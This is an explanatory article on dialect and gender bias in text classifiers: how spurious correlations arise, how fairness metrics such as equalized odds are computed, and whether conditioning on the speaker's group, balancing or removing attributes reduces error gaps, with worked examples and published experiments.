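# Spurious correlations with social attributes in text classifiers, and whether conditioning on the speaker's attributes reduces the bias

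## What it means for a classifier to use who is speaking

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "offensive" or "positive", to a piece of writing. Social media companies use classifiers to filter posts, and recruiters can use them to sort people by occupation. Many classifiers make more mistakes on the writing of some social groups than others, and dialect gives some of the clearest examples. African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday" in Standard American English (SAE). *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Alphabet's unit Jigsaw, gave the AAE sentence a score of 95% and the SAE sentence 6%.

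(Nobody will be able to rerun that comparison for much longer. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe the tool as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement.)

One possible way to reduce the bias is to give the classifier information about the speaker, such as their dialect. The model could then, in principle, treat "his ass" as a pronoun. Much more crudely, it could learn only that the group correlates with the label. The outcome depends on the training data and on how the model incorporates the information.

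### From texts to a score

A classifier is trained on texts that each have a task label y, the answer it should give, often chosen by a person (an annotator) who read the text. An encoder turns each text x into a vector h(x), a list of numbers called features. In a simple system, each feature records whether a particular word occurs, while in a neural network the encoder learns its own features. A final layer c weighs the features and outputs a probability for each label. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the whole classifier as f(x) = c(h(x)).

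The loss is a number for how wrong the output is. A common choice, cross-entropy, charges −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. An offensive tweet that gets 0.9 for "offensive" costs 0.11, and one that gets 0.1 costs 2.30. Training adjusts the weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, split that average by label y and social group g:

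L = Σ (n_yg / n) × L_yg

The sum runs over every combination of label and group. Here n is the total number of texts, n_yg is the number with that label from that group, and L_yg is their average loss. The average loss of a combination with four times as many texts therefore counts four times as much. Training gives weight to any feature that lowers the total loss, whether or not a sensible reader would accept that feature as grounds for the label.

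### The speaker, the person mentioned and the annotator

A classifier can misclassify a text because of whom the text mentions. Words like "Muslim" and "gay" are called identity terms. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gave an open toxicity model two versions of a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a lady. The version with "That Christian guy" scored 0.68, and the version with "That Muslim guy" scored 0.90. A moderator who set the threshold at 0.70 would flag only the second. The writer's religion plays no part in either score.

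The speaker is the person who wrote or said the text, as distinct from the people it mentions. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, call bias about people mentioned explicit and bias about authors implicit, since in the second case the text need not name any group. In their example, a neural network labelled a cheerful message about visiting a friend's new home positive when it contained "Yes, I going to" and negative when it contained "Yup, I goin to", though neither wording has anything to do with sentiment. To reduce explicit bias, an engineer can copy the training sentences and swap one identity term for another, but a way of writing has no single word to swap.

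According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Their labels reflect those attitudes, and the classifier is trained to reproduce the labels as if they were correct.

### The data that most experiments share

Much of the evidence on dialect rests on one collection of tweets. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected 2013 tweets tagged with a US location and matched each one to its census block group, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people. After filtering, they had 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. They had no record of users' race, so they assigned each user the average racial makeup of the places the user tweeted from. They then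 fitted a topic model, a statistical model that learns which words go with which makeup. The model gives every tweet its own mixture of four topics, one per census category, so it allows for the same person writing one tweet in AAE and the next in something closer to SAE.

The result is a probability that a tweet's language is AAE-like. Blodgett and colleagues regard the census figures as a rough proxy for the author and note that some AAE speakers are not African American. Researchers still use the corpus. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses 2,019 of its tweets, each with an SAE translation.

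Elazar and Goldberg turned the corpus into a sentiment task. They kept tweets whose inferred dialect had a probability above 80%, picked those with positive or negative emojis, used the emoji as the task label and then deleted it from the text. The labels are noisy. ("You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy" counts as negative.) Han and colleagues call their version MOJI and train on 100,000 tweets, in these proportions:

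| | Happy | Sad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAE | 40% | 10% |
| SAE | 10% | 40% |

Because the researchers chose that skew, MOJI can show how a known imbalance affects a classifier, but not how often such imbalances arise naturally. It also has no annotators whose attitudes could affect the labels.

The other recurring dataset has a natural imbalance. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) searched a web crawl for lines of the form "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" and collected 397,340 biographies. The classifier gets each biography without that first sentence and must choose among 28 occupations. Gender is taken from the pronouns, so it is the gender of the person described. That person may well have written the biography, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could not be sure. The dataset is therefore about people mentioned, and a remedy that works on it may not work for speakers.

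### Representing an attribute and using it

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the task label that holds in the training data but is not a sound reason for the label. MOJI contains one by design. A rule that ignores every emotional word and answers "happy" for AAE and "sad" for SAE is right on 80% of the training tweets, but on only half of a test set with equal numbers in all four combinations of dialect and sentiment. The network that Elazar and Goldberg trained on a balanced version of the task, where dialect gave no help, reached 67.4%, which is lower than the rule's accuracy on the skewed data.

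A classifier can also use dialect to understand what a text means, as a competent reader would. "His ass" means something different in African American English (AAE), and a slur that a community has reclaimed can still be offensive when an outsider uses it. The training loss does not distinguish this use of dialect from the shortcut, because both lower it.

When people say a model "knows" the speaker's race, they conflate two things. One is whether the model represents the attribute, meaning that somebody can recover it from the vector h(x). The test is to freeze the encoder, train a second classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, and see whether it beats chance. Elazar and Goldberg did this with the encoder from their balanced sentiment task and recovered race (as inferred from dialect) 64.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

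A model uses an attribute if changing the signs of that attribute, with everything else fixed, changes the output. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names from the biographies and swapped the other gender markers, such as "she" and "he". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on how the model encoded the text.

If nothing can recover the attribute from h(x), the predictions cannot depend on it, but an attribute may be recoverable without affecting the predictions. The 64.5% figure doesn't show whether the final layer puts any weight on the part of the vector that reveals race. Elazar and Goldberg conclude only that text classifiers "likely condition on" such attributes. The swap test can miss dependence on the attribute because it only covers the words on the list. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted those words, a neural network could still tell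 men's biographies from women's 68.2% of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of each in every occupation. Dialect has no such list, so researchers write whole texts twice, as *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) does with 35 matched pairs.

A classifier can use a speaker's social attributes without causing harm, so finding harm requires counting its errors. The occupation network in *Bias in Bios* put some weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it performed about equally well for both genders.

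### Counting errors by group

Suppose someone tests an offensive-tweet classifier on 1,000 tweets from speakers of each dialect. All the numbers here are invented, including the shares of offensive tweets.

| | AAE speakers | SAE speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive tweets | 200 | 300 |
| Offensive tweets flagged | 180 | 270 |
| Inoffensive tweets | 800 | 700 |
| Inoffensive tweets flagged | 160 | 70 |
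| All tweets flagged | 340 | 340 |

The true positive rate is the share of offensive tweets that the classifier flags. It is 90% for both AAE speakers (180/200) and SAE speakers (270/300). The false positive rate is the share of inoffensive tweets that the classifier flags. It is 20% for AAE speakers (160/800) and 10% for SAE speakers (70/700). An error gap is the difference between groups in either rate, so the false positive gap here is 10 percentage points.

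*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines three standards a classifier might have to meet. The classifier's prediction is Ŷ, the true label is Y and the group is A.

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The classifier in the table meets this standard because it flags 34% of the tweets in each group, although it is twice as likely to flag an inoffensive AAE tweet as an inoffensive SAE tweet. A perfect classifier would not meet it, since it would flag 20% of one group and 30% of the other. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity for both reasons.

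Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1. The classifier in the table doesn't meet this standard because its false positive rates differ. Cutting the wrongly flagged AAE tweets from 160 to 80 would make those rates equal, but the classifier would then flag 26% of AAE tweets and 34% of SAE tweets, which violates demographic parity. When the groups differ in how often the label is true, a classifier can meet both standards only if it flags offensive and inoffensive tweets at the same rate, which makes it useless for detecting offensive tweets.

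Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates only for the "advantaged" outcome, such as getting a loan. In moderation, the advantaged outcome is not being flagged. The example in the table would pass if "offensive" were the positive label, because the true positive rate would be 90% for both groups. But inoffensive tweets go unflagged 80% of the time for AAE speakers and 90% of the time for SAE speakers, which is why Sap and colleagues treat a gap in false positives as a breach of equal opportunity.

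Many studies that test remedies avoid this choice by computing the true positive rate for every label. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) square the gap for each label, average the squares and take the square root. The gaps in the table are 0 and 10 points, so the result is 7.1. In a real example, one of the occupation classifiers in *Bias in Bios* recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier identified correctly.

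All these measures are easy to apply because they need only the predictions, the labels and the groups. But they don't show whether a model used the attribute, and they can mislead if the labels are wrong. Suppose the annotators had made the same mistake as the classifier and labeled those 160 inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive. The AAE column would then have 360 "offensive" tweets, 340 of them flagged, and 640 inoffensive ones, none of them flagged. The false positive rate for AAE speakers would drop from 20% to zero, although the classifier's predictions would be unchanged.

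### Balance the data, remove the attribute, or condition on it

Balanced training makes the four cells count equally. In MOJI, one can weight each tweet in the two large cells by 0.625 and each tweet in the two small ones by 2.5, or discard tweets until each cell has 10,000. Either way, the rule "AAE means happy" no longer helps the model fit the training data. The method needs the speaker's attribute only during training.

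Attribute removal changes the vector h(x) rather than the data. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from the vector while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The method of Ravfogel and colleagues fits a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction it uses from the vectors, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing the larger group. They caution that removing the attribute this way does not in general make a model satisfy equalized odds or equal opportunity. If removal works, the model also loses any information about the attribute that it could have used to tell the pronoun from the insult.

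Conditioning instead gives the model the speaker's attribute. Han and colleagues test a design in which every text goes through a shared encoder and a second encoder reserved for the speaker's group, and the final layer receives both outputs. The AAE encoder can then learn AAE meanings without changing those learned for other groups. In its basic form, this design requires knowing the speaker's group each time the classifier runs. It also makes it easy for the model to use the group as a shortcut for predicting the label if the training data are skewed, so Han and colleagues combine it with balanced training.

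## What probability theory says about ignoring or using the speaker's group

Giving a classifier the speaker's group can reduce its bias or increase it, depending on how the bias arose. One cause is that the groups have different label rates in the training data, as in MOJI, where most AAE tweets are happy and most SAE tweets are sad. Another is that a word means different things in different groups. Real data can have both problems at once, but the two examples below treat them separately to keep the arithmetic simple. They use invented numbers and an idealised model that has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

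### When groups have different label rates

Suppose the training texts come equally from two groups. Positive texts make up 80% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's, so half of all the texts are positive. A new text from group A contains a word that is three times as likely to appear in negative texts as in positive ones, whichever group wrote them.

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the word equal the odds before seeing it times the word's likelihood ratio. A model that receives the group as an input starts from odds of 4:1 for "positive". Multiplying these by the word's likelihood ratio of 1/3 gives odds of 4:3, or a probability of 57%.

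Balanced training makes the group uninformative about the label, so the starting odds are 1:1. The word brings them to 1:3, or 25%.

A model with neither the group input nor balanced training gives a probability in between, because it can partly infer the group from the writing. Suppose the text has a dialect cue that indicates the right group 7 times in 9 and provides no further information about the label once the group is known. Of the texts with A's cue, 7/9 × 4/5 + 2/9 × 1/5 = 2/3 are positive, which is odds of 2:1. The word lowers these odds to 2:3, a probability of 40%.

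The same sums for a text from B with the same word (and B's cue) complete the picture:

| Probability of "positive" | Text from A | Text from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group as input | 57% | 8% |
| Group inferred from the cue | 40% | 14% |
| Balanced training | 25% | 25% |

Explicit conditioning on its own makes this problem worse. It nearly doubles the difference between the groups, from 26 points to 49, and is the only one of the three methods that labels A's text positive. Once the data are balanced, adding the group input does no harm, though it doesn't help in this example, where the result is still 25%.

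Is 57% actually a mistake? If the classifier will run on texts with the same 4:1 split, 57% is the correct probability, and the balanced model will be less accurate overall. It is a mistake if the split is an accident of how somebody collected the data, or if the split later changes. (Even where the split is real, someone in A who writes an unhappy text can get the wrong label because other people in A are usually cheerful. Probability theory can't settle whether that is acceptable.)

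### When a word means different things

Now suppose that half of each group's texts are offensive, so the group alone doesn't help predict whether a text is offensive. One word occurs in 20% of offensive texts in both groups. It occurs in 5% of the majority's inoffensive texts but 20% of the minority's, because minority speakers also use it innocently. Minority speakers wrote a tenth of the texts, and nothing else in a text indicates the writer's group.

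Across both groups, the word appears in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% of inoffensive texts, so a pooled model, which ignores the group, gives any text with the word a 20 / (20 + 6.5) = 75% probability of being offensive. Balanced training, which here means weighting the two groups equally, raises the 6.5% to 12.5% and lowers the probability to 62%. A model with the group as an input gives the correct probabilities, which are 20 / (20 + 20) = 50% for the minority and 20 / (20 + 5) = 80% for the majority.

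The balanced model's estimate of 62% is wrong for both groups, and balancing may not change any decisions. If a moderator removes every text scored above 50%, the pooled and balanced models remove the same texts, including 20% of the minority's inoffensive texts and 5% of the majority's, so the false positive gap stays at 15 points.

With the same 50% threshold, conditioning lowers the minority's false positive rate to zero, below the majority's 5%. It also lowers the minority's true positive rate to zero, while the majority's stays at 20%. In minority texts the word is no evidence either way, so a model that has only this word to use stops flagging those texts and misses the offensive ones it used to catch. Real texts contain other words, but the model still has to learn which of them signal offence in minority texts, and it has only a tenth of the data to learn from.

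The most important assumption is that only the explicit input reveals the group. Elazar and Goldberg's probe could recover dialect from a sentiment network's vectors better than chance, so an ordinary network's answer may already move part of the way from 75% to 50% without that input. Adding the input would then change the answer by less than the full 25 points. Attribute removal would undo the network's own shift, because a model whose vectors carry no trace of dialect can only give the pooled answer.

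### Using the group in training and averaging it out afterwards

A classifier that receives only the text x computes, in effect, a weighted average over groups:

p(y | x) = Σ_g p(y | x, g) p(g | x)

The weight p(g | x) is the probability that a member of group g wrote this text, and it is where the dialect cue enters. Back-door adjustment, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, swaps that weight for the group's overall share:

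p(y | do(x)) = Σ_g p(y | x, g) p(g)

The notation do(x) means that somebody sets x from outside, and the formula was designed to answer the causal question of what would then happen to y. The answer is correct only if x does not affect g and g accounts for every route by which something else could influence both x and y.

In the example with different label rates, the adjusted answer is 0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 8% = 32% for both groups. The dialect cue no longer matters, although the result isn't quite the 25% of balanced training. In the example with the ambiguous word, the adjusted answer is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%, which is slightly worse for the minority than ignoring the group. Averaging over groups discards the speaker's own group, the one fact that would have helped.

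Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, applied the formula to text classification. They assume that the group is known for every training text but for none of the texts to be classified later. Their method adds two features to each training text, one per group, and fits a logistic regression (a model that adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total to a probability). To classify a new text, it computes the probability once for each group and averages the two. Because the regression penalises large weights and the group features are strong predictors, it puts less weight on words that merely go with the group. Making the group features ten times larger strengthens this effect.

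They tested this on 6,000 Twitter users, predicting from each user's tweets whether the user was in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the group. They selected users so that between 10% and 90% of the men were New Yorkers, and varied that share separately in the training and test data. When the two shares differed most, the stronger version was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When they matched, it was about 2 points less accurate. The weights on gendered words had shrunk almost to zero, while the weights on words linked to the cities had shrunk much less.

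One test used a naturally occurring shift in the Canadian Parliament. The task was to predict a member's party from speeches, and the group was whether that party was in government. In the older training data every Liberal was in government, and in the test data every Conservative was. With five examples from the newer parliament added to the training data, discarding data until all combinations of party and government status were equally common beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment overtook it once there were 58 newer examples. That makes sense, because no method could separate the language of Liberals from the language of people in government using the older data alone.

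These experiments measure overall accuracy when the link between group and label changes, which Landeiro and Culotta call "confounding shift" in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018). The results do not include error gaps between men and women, and Landeiro and Culotta state that their goal is robustness rather than fairness. They also found "over-adjustment", where controlling for some variables lowered accuracy. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the method to clinical notes from two sources, encoded with a neural network as well as by word counts. Han and colleagues use the same average to run their gated model when the speaker's group is unknown.

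The group labels have to be accurate. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, deliberately recorded the wrong gender for a growing share of the Twitter users. The standard deviation of the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) across test conditions rose from 0.028 with none wrong to 0.062 with 20% wrong. Random errors make the group look less related to the class label than it is, so the regression corrects too little.

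Their remedy estimates the true correlation from the known error rate of the gender classifier, then changes some of the guessed genders until the data match the estimate. With their best gender classifier, which had an F1 of 0.784, this cut the standard deviation from 0.064 to 0.021. With one that scored 0.557, it raised the figure from 0.072 to 0.124. Anyone who wants to adjust for race using dialect labels inferred from census data, as in the Blodgett corpus, faces the same difficulty. (Even the "true" genders in these experiments came from matching first names to census lists.)

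### Why the correlation exists

A table of groups and labels isn't enough to determine whether a model should ignore the link between them. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Pizza with praise and sushi with complaint each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two reverse pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0.6 these are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the same proportions as in the example with different label rates. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of any review.

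A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If half of all reviews contain a negation, equally often in positive and negative ones, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task. The grammar is tiny and assumes that the text causes the label, but one counterexample is enough to refute a rule that relies on correlations alone.

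For a finer distinction, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, borrow two quantities from Pearl:

- The probability of necessity: take texts that have both the feature and the label, replace the feature with something else that fits, and ask how often the label would change.
- The probability of sufficiency: take texts that have neither, add the feature, and ask how often the label would appear.

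A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a model should be able to detect it without treating every "not" as negative.

The usual remedies affect these features differently. Joshi and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They studied an irrelevant feature, an added "!!", and a necessary one, the number of words the sentences share. For each feature, they balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. Performance barely depended on the group for "!!" but varied a lot for shared words, even though neither feature was correlated with the label in the training data. They then applied Ravfogel and colleagues' removal method. Removing "!!" barely reduced accuracy, but removing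 most of the information about shared words sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest examples.

Dialect can be either kind of feature. A spelling like "goin" resembles the director's name, since respelling it wouldn't change whether a message is happy. But whether "his ass" is an insult depends on the dialect around it, much as the meaning of "good" depends on a nearby "not". If that is right, removing dialect from the vector would make the model classify such phrases less accurately. This is an argument by analogy, since Joshi and colleagues did not test dialect. Their two probabilities are also hard to measure, because someone has to label each altered text.

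### Which fairness standard follows from the cause

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask what it would take for an attribute to make no difference at all. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. For dialect, that is the same message in AAE or in SAE. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Nobody observes both versions of an ordinary tweet, so they derive conditions that such a classifier must meet on data people do have. The conditions turn out to be two familiar fairness standards, equalized odds and demographic parity:

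| How labels arise | Why attribute and label go together | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label shapes the text | Any of the reasons they consider | Equalized odds |
| The text shapes the label | An unobserved common cause, but no selection of texts | Demographic parity |
| The text shapes the label | Selection of texts, but no common cause, and a "purely spurious" link | Equalized odds |

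A link is purely spurious if the part of the text that the attribute affects adds no information about the label once the attribute and the rest of the text are known.

On this account, MOJI probably belongs in the top row, because a mood produces both the tweet and its emoji. Offensiveness labels seem different, because annotators assign them after reading the text. If a common cause links group and offensiveness label, an invariant classifier must satisfy demographic parity, the standard that Hardt and colleagues reject. But the causal direction between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein notes that a writer may have had the label in mind before writing, even if an annotator assigns it later.

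Using the penalty for the wrong direction can lower accuracy or make a classifier more sensitive to the attribute. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon clothing reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one test, they used data where the star rating shaped the text and added a fake attribute by altering common words such as "the". With the matching penalty (equalized odds), switching the fake attribute changed 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to work well reduced accuracy. In another test, where the attribute was the review's sentiment and the label was the product category, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to sentiment than it was with no penalty. None of the attributes they tested were attributes of the speaker.

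Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee invariance, so researchers still need to alter texts and compare the outputs. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) pairs these invariance tests with sensitivity tests, in which researchers make the smallest change to a text that should reverse its label. Sensitivity tests matter because a classifier that gives every text the same score would pass every invariance test.

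Invariance also has a drawback for ambiguous words. An invariant classifier must ignore any part of the text that the attribute influences, even if that part is informative about the label wherever the classifier is used. Veitch and colleagues prove that ignoring it gives the best worst-case performance, but only under further assumptions, including that the link between the attribute and the label is purely spurious. Their definition of invariance also covers only classifiers whose sole input is the text. A classifier that also received the dialect could, in principle, give "I saw his ass yesterday" in AAE and "I saw him yesterday" in SAE the same score without ignoring the words that differ, by interpreting each sentence in its own dialect.

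### Equal outcomes without the group as an input

A developer might want equal outcomes across groups without letting the finished classifier use the group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study methods that use the group in training to equalise the share of positive decisions, then produce a classifier that does not take the group as input. They prove that the most accurate rule under such a constraint instead computes p(y | x, g), with the group included, and compares the result with a separate threshold t_g for each group. A group-blind classifier that accepts the same share of each group can at best match this rule's accuracy. Separate thresholds are also optimal when the constraint is equal false positive rates.

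In the example with different label rates, the model with the group input gave 57% for A's text and 8% for B's. Thresholds of 80% for A and 20% for B cancel the groups' different starting odds, so both texts are classified as negative and every decision matches the balanced model's.

A classifier that ignores the speaker's group can reach parity only through features that correlate with the group. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data in which past decisions depended only on work experience, and women had, on average, less experience and longer hair. The method they tested nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough. A text classifier could use dialect spellings in the same way. A moderation model trained to flag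 both groups at equal rates might learn to flag posts with AAE spellings less often, which would not help a Black speaker who writes in SAE.

They repeated the comparison on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "reject". At equal accuracy, the group-blind method admitted women at 77.6% of the men's rate, compared with 78.3% for separate thresholds. The difference was small, but the group-blind method could get no closer to parity, whereas separate thresholds could nearly reach it by losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) treats the hair-length result as a warning about methods that aim for parity regardless of what caused the disparity.

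The proof assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities p(y | x, g), and it measures accuracy against labels that may be biased. Lipton and colleagues also say that their results do not directly apply to equality of opportunity, the standard that most trials on text use. The theorem therefore shows that ignoring the group can't beat using it optimally, but not that a real model trained on a finite sample will use it well.

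### How a group input can hurt the group

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes two minimum requirements for a model that uses group attributes. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model without the attributes, and no group should get more accurate predictions by reporting another group's attributes. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either, because it minimises the average error over everyone.

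Using the speaker's group can make predictions worse for some people if the model is too simple to express how the group matters. In one paper's example, the correct answer is "positive" for 25 young men and 25 old women, and "negative" for 24 young women and 27 old men. A generic model answers "negative" for everyone and makes 50 errors. A linear model with one term for sex and one for age can't represent the pattern, because being young makes "positive" the right answer for men but the wrong one for women. At best it makes 24 errors, all on the young women, whom the generic model classified correctly.

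The same limit applies to the ambiguous word if the classifier is a logistic regression with one term for the word and one for the speaker's group. The group term can raise or lower every minority text's score by the same amount, but it can't change what the word contributes. The regression, fitted to the data in that example, gives a minority text with the word a 74% probability of being offensive, compared with 75% without the group input. To reach 50%, it would need a term for the combination of word and group, or a separate component for each group, as in Han and colleagues' gated model. Landeiro and Culotta's regression has no such combined terms, so it could not have learned group-specific meanings even before the averaging step.

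The clinical evidence suggests that such harm is common. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six medical datasets, mostly with age and sex as the groups. The standard design was a logistic regression with one term per attribute value. On four of the six datasets, it produced a statistically significant violation in the error rate of at least one group. In another model, which predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. Men in the "other" race category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. These models used medical records, so the numbers don't carry over to text, but a text classifier can be checked the same way, by training one additional model without the attribute and comparing the errors for each group.

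They prove that a model meets both requirements on its training data if it does as well for each group as a model built for that group. Training a separate model for each group achieves this. Whether the gain holds on new data depends on the size of the group. The number of examples needed under their bound grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large needs roughly four times as many examples. In one of the medical datasets, separate models raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

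## Training experiments that vary the data and the model

The calculations so far assumed a model that had learned the exact probabilities in its training data. A real network learns from a limited sample and can often fit that sample in several ways. Researchers test what real networks learn by controlling the correlation between group and label in the training data, training a classifier on that data and counting its errors.

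### Splitting the labels 4:1

Liu and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and equal numbers of texts from two groups of speakers. Positive texts outnumbered negative ones 4:1 in one group, and the ratio was reversed in the other. No group or label was scarce overall, so scarcity can't explain a difference in errors.

They trained a convolutional network, which looks for short runs of words, on three tasks: the emoji-based sentiment task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and predicting whether a tweet is hate speech. In the sentiment task, "race" means inferred dialect. Half of each group's test texts were positive.

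| Task and attribute (4:1 group / 1:4 group) | False positives, 4:1 group | False positives, 1:4 group | False negatives, 4:1 group | False negatives, 1:4 group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race (white / Black) | 47.0% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 62.8% |
| Mentions, race (white / Black) | 48.7% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 34.9% |
| Mentions, gender (men / women) | 23.9% | 12.3% | 13.1% | 23.0% |
| Mentions, age (18–34 / 35 and over) | 24.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% | 26.4% |
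| Hate speech, race (white / non-white) | 80.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 49.4% |

A false positive in the first row is a sad tweet that the classifier labelled happy. It made this mistake on 47% of white speakers' sad tweets and 23% of Black speakers'. It also labelled 63% of Black speakers' happy tweets sad, compared with 21% of white speakers'. In every row, the errors skew towards the label that was more common for that group in training.

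The gaps were larger where the task was harder. The classifier was right on 61% of the sentiment tweets, with gaps of 24 and 41 points, and on 82% of the tweets in the gender test, with gaps of 12 and 10. Bayes' rule predicts this, since the starting odds matter more when the rest of the evidence is weak. (Tweets may also reveal race more clearly than gender, so the comparison isn't clean.)

To see which words were responsible, Liu and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the speaker's group. They trained an "explainer" for each network, which assigns each word in the text a share of the credit for a prediction. The more uneven they made the split in the data, the more the two networks' important words overlapped, and the more the groups' rates of positive predictions diverged.

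The overlap fits the idea that the classifier had learned to use dialect, but emotional words also help to predict the group in skewed data, so the group network may have learned to use sentiment words too. The explainer's figures for how much each word contributed are also only estimates, because nobody removed the words to see whether the prediction changed. The error rates are stronger evidence, since only the split varied.

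### Correcting the split

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Debiased-TC, puts a "corrector" in front of the classifier. The corrector gives each word a weight, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to improve the classifier's predictions and worsen those of a second network trained to predict the speaker's group.

They compared it with two ways of balancing the data. The first added texts until each group had a 1:1 ratio of labels. The second reweighted the existing texts with a formula that, for an exact 4:1 split, gives the weights described earlier for MOJI (0.625 and 2.5). Each cell below shows the false positive gap, then the false negative gap, in percentage points.

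| Task and attribute | No remedy | Added texts | Reweighting | Debiased-TC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 23.6 / 41.5 | 21.0 / 3.9 | 25.5 / 41.4 | 6.1 / 4.6 |
| Mentions, race | 32.7 / 17.6 | 1.3 / 7.3 | 24.7 / 19.5 | 3.6 / 2.4 |
| Mentions, gender | 11.6 / 10.0 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 12.7 / 10.2 | 4.0 / 3.0 |
| Mentions, age | 15.0 / 10.0 | 3.7 / 1.6 | 16.5 / 8.7 | 7.3 / 2.9 |
| Hate speech, race | 78.6 / 37.2 | 88.8 / 26.2 | 87.5 / 31.9 | 76.0 / 17.1 |

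Debiased-TC at least halved every gap in the first four rows, while accuracy rose in some rows and fell by less than half a point in the others. With a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, it lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The comparison favours Debiased-TC somewhat, because the corrector also learned from the validation data, which the other methods used only to decide when to stop training.

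The failure of reweighting is harder to interpret because, for the recurrent network on sentiment, every reported figure is the same to two decimal places with and without reweighting. This suggests that reweighting had no effect in that run, so the result is weak evidence about whether it works when applied properly.

### What a constructed imbalance leaves out

Adding texts to the hate speech data removed its 4:1 split, but the false positive gap grew from 79 points to 89, so the split can't be the main cause of the gap. The two groups may tweet about different topics, or the annotators may have judged their tweets differently, but Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

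Balancing the sentiment data also left a false positive gap of 21 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the added texts contained no dialect features, so they didn't help break the link between dialect and label. The gap may also remain because some words mean different things in the two dialects. In the earlier example of an ambiguous word, balanced training did not change the false positive gap.

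As with MOJI, researchers chose the skew, so the results can't show how strongly group and label are linked in natural data. They also can't show how much of a real classifier's error gap comes from that link, because a speaker's group may also be tied to topic, text length and label quality, and equalising the labels leaves those ties in place.

### Identity terms: adding and swapping text

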